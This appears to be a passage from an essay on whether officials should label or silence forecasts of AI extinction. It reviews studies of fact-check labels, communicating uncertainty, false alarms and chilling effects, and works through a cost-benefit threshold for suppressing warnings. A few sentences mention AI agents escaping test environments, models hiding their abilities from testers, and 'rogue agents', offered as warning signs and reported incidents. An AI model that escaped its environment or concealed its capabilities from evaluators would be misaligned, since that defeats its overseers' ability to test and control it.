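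Adding a "TRUE" stamp to headlines that had passed a check removed the problem and even slightly reversed it. In the example above, fact-checkers would then label 40% of true headlines as well as 40% of false ones, so readers could learn nothing about a headline's accuracy from a missing label.

Labelling true claims as well as false ones works only if someone can verify the true ones. An agency could label an accurate report of a survey of AI researchers "TRUE" and a misquotation "FALSE", but neither label suits Evan Hubinger's forecast of extinction. The forecast would appear unlabelled among labelled posts, and some readers would assume it had passed a check. A third label, "nobody can check this yet", might help, though Pennycook and his colleagues did not test one.

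Labels also miss accurate statements that mislead. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a Chicago Tribune headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was true, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had killed him. Facebook users shared the story more than any other in the first three months of 2021, and researchers estimate that it damaged attitudes to vaccination far more than posts that fact-checkers had marked as false. An accurate headline about AI agents breaking into a company could similarly persuade people that extinction is near.

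### What happens when a true claim gets a label

Officials who rule on disputed science will sometimes label a true claim as misinformation, as platforms could easily have done with early posts about airborne COVID-19. An experiment with 434 Americans in April 2017 tested the effect of a mistaken warning. Participants watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about it. Some read an accurate article followed by a warning that part of it was inaccurate.

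The false warning reduced correct answers about the speeches by about eight percentage points for one set of facts and about five for another, though the smaller drop could have been due to chance. The warning also made the article seem less credible. People who got the warning still remembered more than those who had read a vague article without the facts, so it took away only part of what they had learned.

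A label can make people doubt a true claim even if it doesn't call the claim false. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that the label "AI-generated" made people more sceptical of headlines that were true or written by humans. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another, which researchers usually consider small effects. These labels described where the content came from, not whether it was true. A "disputed" label on a forecast about AI would probably lower belief in it too, however good the forecast was.

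Efforts against misinformation can also make people more suspicious in general. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three may lead people to doubt true information as well as false.

### What it costs to admit uncertainty

A public body could describe what it doesn't know instead of issuing verdicts. Many officials expect this to reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that belief in four online experiments with 4,249 people.

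In the first experiment, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, giving a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the verbal statement reduced that trust by 0.21. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty.

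The team then ran a version on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Saying that the rate was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. This is another reason for an AI panel to print numbers alongside its words.

But these figures were measurements of the present, with narrow ranges. The unemployment range stayed within 5% of the estimate, while forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI have run from less than one in a million to more than one in three. Showing a range may also reduce trust more for a forecast than for a measurement. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single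 number.

Openness can also make people less willing to follow advice. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reported that being open about the vaccines' drawbacks made people less willing to accept them but increased trust. The experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. A health agency that wants people to get vaccinated next month faces a trade-off between acceptance and trust. A scientific panel on AI has less to lose from openness, because it doesn't need millions of people to act right away.

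Statements about the quality of evidence, like those in the climate panel's reports, also affect trust and what people are willing to do. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* found that people who were told the evidence for eye protection against COVID-19 was low quality trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than people who were told it was high quality. Lower trust is appropriate, though, if the evidence really is poor.

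### What a change of position does to trust

Sounding certain can reduce trust later. In a trial reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 328 people read a government representative's announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, in a version that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty. Both groups trusted the representative equally at first. Trust fell in both groups after they read conflicting information, but it ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower among those who had read the certain version.

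So sounding certain didn't help the government at first, and it later reduced people's trust in it. WHO's "FACT" post about airborne spread sounded about as certain as an announcement can.

However, admitting uncertainty can make some people less willing to accept a change. *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations* describes a trial in which health advice changed as new evidence came in. When the first statement admitted uncertainty, people who had been unlikely to agree with the final advice were more willing to accept it, while those who had been likely to agree were less willing. An official who admits early that AI forecasts are weak might therefore make later rules more acceptable to sceptics but lose some supporters.

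Surveys give weaker evidence. *Conflict among experts in health recommendations*, which used a national US survey, concluded that perceiving conflict and uncertainty among experts affects people's trust in health information. But people who already distrust experts may be more likely to notice conflict.

The vaccine trial comes closest to testing a public reversal, but the doubt in it came from conflicting information. An official who retracts a statement also has to admit a mistake. Neither trial shows how trust changes when a real institution takes months or decades to withdraw its position, as WHO did on airborne spread and the US government did on cholesterol.

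### An experiment on labels for forecasts

Most label experiments use claims that researchers know to be false, so they show little about labels on contested forecasts. Pennycook and his colleagues chose false headlines from stories that fact-checkers had found to be complete fabrications. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes that the field has mostly studied corrections of false claims and paid comparatively little attention to true ones.

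Running the same experiments on forecasts would not show whether labels make people's beliefs more accurate. Researchers know that a fabricated story is false, so they can count a drop in belief as an improvement. They can't do the same when a label on Hubinger's forecast persuades someone to lower their own estimate from 10% to 5%, because nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

A better experiment would also include a question with a known answer. It could show people several posts about AI, including Hubinger's forecast, Jensen Huang's estimate of 0%, and one accurate and one false report of a survey. Participants would give their own estimate of the risk and guess the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which was 5%. They would also say which posts they would share and how much they trusted the labeller.

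One of the seven groups would see no labels. The other six would see the two forecasts with the word "false", the words "experts disagree", or a short note giving the range of expert estimates, and each label would come from either a scientific panel or the participant's own government. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 people divided by the square of the effect size, so the experiment would need about 710 people per group, or 5,000 altogether, to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. That is slightly fewer than Pennycook and his colleagues recruited for their first experiment.

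Two weeks later, researchers would question the same people again, because the effects of corrections often fade within days or weeks. They would first tell half of those who had seen labels that the labeller had withdrawn the labels. Everyone would then rate the labeller again and judge a statement it had made on an unrelated subject, such as vaccines. This would show whether a mistake about AI damages trust in the labeller's other advice.

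If the word "false" lowered people's own estimates but didn't improve their guesses about what researchers think, the label would have persuaded them without informing them. If the note giving the range improved those guesses, and people lost less trust in the labeller when it was withdrawn than when the "false" label was, a public body would have a good reason to publish ranges instead of labelling forecasts "false".

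## Which mistake costs more, a false alarm or a silenced warning

How sure officials should be before labeling a warning as misinformation depends partly on what happens if they are wrong. They might let through a false alarm, which is a mistaken warning that people act on, or silence a correct warning, so that nobody acts in time. Experiments on how labels affect people's beliefs can't determine how sure officials should be.

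### How the stakes change the standard of proof

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists face this choice whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking a drug for a lethal ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question that way.

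The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the idea to earlier stages of research, such as choosing a method. A toxicologist who sets a strict standard for statistical significance will raise fewer false alarms about a chemical but miss more real dangers, while a looser standard has the opposite effect.

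The same applies to tests of AI models. Suppose 10 models out of 100 could help someone build a weapon. A test with a high bar for flagging models might flag six of them and one harmless model, while a test with a low bar might flag nine of them and 12 harmless models. Only a better test would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

Jeffrey (1956) made the classic objection that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already answered a similar objection by saying that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. I find that answer too quick, because a person can be 70% confident of something without first accepting a theory about their own confidence.

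The dispute matters less for public bodies. A scientific panel can follow Jeffrey's advice and publish the evidence with whatever probabilities it supports. But an agency that labels a post "false" has rejected a hypothesis, so it needs some view of how much harm a mistake would do.

### When silencing a warning could pay

A simple calculation gives officials a rough test. Let p be the chance that a warning is right, C the cost of needless precaution, L the loss if the warning is right and nobody acts on it, and s the share of that loss that acting on it would prevent.

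If the warning is wrong, silencing it saves C. If it is right, silencing it costs sL. Silencing can pay only if the expected saving is larger than the expected cost:

> (1 − p) × C > p × sL, which is the same as p < C ÷ (C + sL)

Suppose that needless precaution would cost $100 billion, that the disaster would cost $100 trillion, and that heeding the warning would avert only 1% of the damage. Then sL is $1 trillion, and the threshold is 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. Officials who think the warning is more likely than that to be right should leave it alone. (Here sL is what heeding saves after paying for the precaution. If the $100 billion still has to come out of it, the threshold is 10%.)

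These figures are illustrative, and changing them makes a big difference.

| Change to the example | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Needless precaution costs $1 trillion | 50% |
| The disaster costs $1,000 trillion | 1% |
| Heeding the warning averts 10% of the loss | 1% |
| Heeding the warning averts 0.1% of the loss | 50% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to sL, so a tenfold error in any of the three numbers can move it from 9% to 1% or 50%. For AI, s may be the hardest to estimate, because it depends on whether a pause or a safety rule would work.

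The officials also need a value for p, which the experts dispute. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is below the 9% threshold, while Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is above it, so an official could silence a warning or allow it depending on which number they used. An official who averaged the final medians of the sceptical and concerned forecasters in the 2023 collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, would get about 10% and allow the warning.

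Even a p below the threshold doesn't justify silencing anyone. The calculation assumes that people who hear a warning will act on it, but a government can let someone speak and then do nothing.

### Prophecies and repeated alarms

One problem with this test is that it protects any prophecy if L is large enough. If officials value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, human extinction costs $80,000 trillion. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about one in 8,000. A prophet might then say that everyone will die unless the world spends $100 billion on a temple. The prophet is almost certainly wrong, but an official would struggle to prove that the chance of the prophecy being true is below one in 8,000 and not, say, one in 5,000. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger talks someone out of their wallet by promising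 an enormous reward.

A good reply is to ask for a mechanism. The prophet can't explain how a temple would save anybody, and it might anger the god instead. The best estimate of s is therefore zero, so the size of L doesn't matter. Officials can also ask what signs should appear beforehand if the warning is right. Someone who warns about AI could name, for example, agents escaping from test environments or models hiding their abilities from testers. Officials should raise p if the signs appear and lower it if they keep failing to appear.

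These are sensible questions to ask before spending $100 billion, but they would be a bad test of who is allowed to speak. Doctors had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer before they understood how. Somebody would also have to judge whether a proposed mechanism was good enough, which is a large part of what AI experts disagree about.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) complains that he has never seen anyone who warns of extinction give a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt but finds that part of the book weak. It is fair to ask for such an explanation, and readers can compare the book with his criticism because both are public.

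Marcus also argues that a decade of extinction talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. If that is right, s could be negative, meaning the warning makes the disaster more likely, and silencing it would be the better choice at any value of p. It is hard to know how much of the money the warnings attracted, since investors could also see how many people used the products.

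But Marcus answers the warnings without asking anyone to ban them. He even credits Jacob Coxon's posts with revealing what people inside the companies think. A month later, Marcus predicted that AI would lead to deaths and called for more regulation, Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. An official rule against alarmism could easily have covered that prediction too.

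*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary by James A. Lewis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, presents fear of AI as the latest in a long line of failed predictions of catastrophe. In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, and in the early 1970s writers called a population of four billion unsustainable. Lewis argues that exaggerated fear leads to bad rules, which stifle economies and hurt poorer people more than elites. That cost is real and belongs in C. If it raised C from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the threshold in the example would rise to 50%.

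The list of failures is weaker evidence. It includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, which Lewis counts as wrong because COVID-19 killed seven million. Most governments would still have done well to listen to that pundit. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war was a real threat to humanity's existence and that dismantling weapons reduced it. Nobody could ever add a correct forecast of extinction to such a list, because nobody would be left to do so.

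False alarms may also use up people's attention, so they ignore the next warning. Suppose each false alarm makes people 10 percentage points less likely to heed a later, correct warning that would have saved $1 trillion. That adds $100 billion to the cost of a false alarm and raises the threshold from 9% to about 17%.

People who give warnings can reduce this harm by stating a probability, since a decade without a catastrophe would refute a prediction of certain doom but not Hubinger's 10% estimate. Many listeners will probably miss the difference, though, especially if reporters leave out the number.

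### What became of 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have published many lists of needless health and environmental scares. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 of these cases for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk wasn't there. This definition comes from an earlier journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

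Only four cases qualified.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
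| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a 1977 decision to require cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, the US government's long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned as badly as before. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it doesn't in people. Hansen and Tickner think regulators couldn't have known this at the time.

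A review of 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms found that only four were, and concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. The review does show that these critics often call a risk imaginary when it is real or when nobody knows yet. But it doesn't show how often warnings turn out to be false, because most of its cases came from a few critics' books and so are a sample of famous complaints about regulation. The sample probably leaves out warnings that everyone quickly forgot, as well as most of the correct warnings that no critic disputed.

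The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. If all 32 unclear cases turned out to be harmless, there could be as many as 36. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

The most important omission for a debate about misinformation is alarms that regulators didn't act on. The MMR autism scare is left out because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, yet the scare led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children. A false claim about AI could also do harm without any regulator acting on it.

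Hansen and Tickner add that false alarms may do less lasting harm because regulators can quickly correct them. That is true of some, such as the swine flu alarm, which was over within a year. But US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and didn't start approving new uses of irradiation until the 1980s. A mistaken pause in AI development could also stay in place after the reasons for it were gone, but governments could still lift it, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction.

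### Who goes quiet

Officials who silence one claim may also discourage other people from saying true things. Researchers have trouble measuring this chilling effect because people who keep quiet are hard to find.

For *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy* (2022), Shir-Raz, Elisha and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and scientists from seven countries who had challenged official positions on COVID-19. The interviewees said newspapers had stopped publishing them and platforms had removed their videos. Some reported losing their jobs or having their medical licences investigated. One said a health authority had written to the president of his university asking for his case to be examined.

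All 13 said none of this had deterred them, although one had felt threatened enough to keep his name off papers he had helped to write. The study is therefore much better evidence of reported pressure than of silence. Shir-Raz and colleagues chose people already known for their criticism and found others through personal contacts. They acknowledge that this method would miss anyone who was too afraid to speak or stopped at the first sign of trouble.

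A much harsher medical blog post, Respectful Insolence's *criticism and quality control ≠ censorship and defamation* (2022), accused the researchers of interviewing "a bunch of cranks" who confused criticism with defamation and quality control with censorship. That is right about some of the complaints, since an article by another doctor attacking someone's views is ordinary debate. Losing a licence goes beyond debate, but the interviewees are anonymous and only their side appears, so readers can't tell whether a medical board had good reason to investigate, such as dangerous advice to patients.

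The evidence from AI companies is more recent and mostly concerns employers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. Staff at Google DeepMind in London object to legally binding limits on what they may say, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covers the same dispute.

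Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that three former employees say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety. The company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they say.

The pressure can also be milder. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official reporting channels. A policy brief, *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, says that anonymous surveys have found fear of retaliation. AIWI, a whistleblower-support group, has invited staff at six leading companies to take a survey, which may provide better numbers.

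Many people still voice concerns about AI risk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports their view that AI's power is outgrowing human control.

None of these reports measures whether a government label made an AI researcher keep quiet, but they make it plausible that one could, since a company that already dislikes public warnings could point to an official "false" label when telling staff to stop. Even a small effect would matter. If silencing one warning has a 5% chance of deterring someone from giving a different, correct one that would have saved $1 trillion, the expected cost is $50 billion, which would cut the threshold in the original example from 9% to about 4.5%.

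### Ruling out claims that the risk is small

The same test applies to people who say there is little to fear. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviews Kaplan about what the incidents with rogue agents did and didn't show. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry.

If officials silence a reassurance, people take precautions that waste C if the reassurance was right and save sL if it was wrong. Silencing it could therefore be worthwhile only if p is above C ÷ (C + sL), the same 9% as before. Anyone who uses this threshold to protect warnings has to accept that it could also support silencing sceptics if p were slightly higher.

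The swine flu alarm shows the harm this could do. In January 1976 a new strain resembling the 1918 flu infected 12 soldiers at an American army base, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, and the minutes record no real discussion of the idea. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, saw only minor symptoms in four, and concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary.

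The programme vaccinated about 40 million people. Officials suspended it in December over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, after reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner don't think the original decision was obviously wrong, given how many people a pandemic could have killed. But storing the vaccine would have kept most of the protection with much less harm, and the person who suggested it was in effect saying the risk might be small.

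A comparison of three policies shows what officials lose by silencing either side. It uses the original figures and sets the chance that the warning is right at 10%. In the third row, people hear both sides and respond correctly 70% of the time, whether or not the warning is right.

| What people may hear | Expected loss if the warning is right | Expected loss if it is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
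| Only reassurance | $100 billion | $0 | $100 billion |
| Only warnings | $0 | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Both | $30 billion | $27 billion | $57 billion |

In this example, open debate beats both kinds of silence as long as people respond correctly more than about 53% of the time.

The result changes when officials know that p is very low. At 0.1%, silencing the warning has an expected cost of $1 billion, while open debate with the same 70% accuracy costs about $30 billion, nearly all of it from needless precaution. This is the best argument for acting against claims that strong evidence has already refuted, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. The argument doesn't apply to AI extinction, because nobody has the evidence to put p that low or anywhere near certainty.

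Extinction is a harder case for defenders of open debate. Suppose it would cost $80,000 trillion and a warning about it has a 10% chance of being correct. A 30% chance of ignoring the warning if it is correct then has an expected cost of $2,400 trillion, while silencing the sceptics would cost only $90 billion. Someone who believes those numbers could conclude that sceptics such as Kaplan and Ball should not be allowed to publish.

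But, as Mill pointed out, a government can act on an opinion and still let people contradict it. Silencing Kaplan would help only if the criticism would otherwise stop a needed precaution. It would also make a bad precaution harder to notice, and nobody yet knows which precautions against AI would work.
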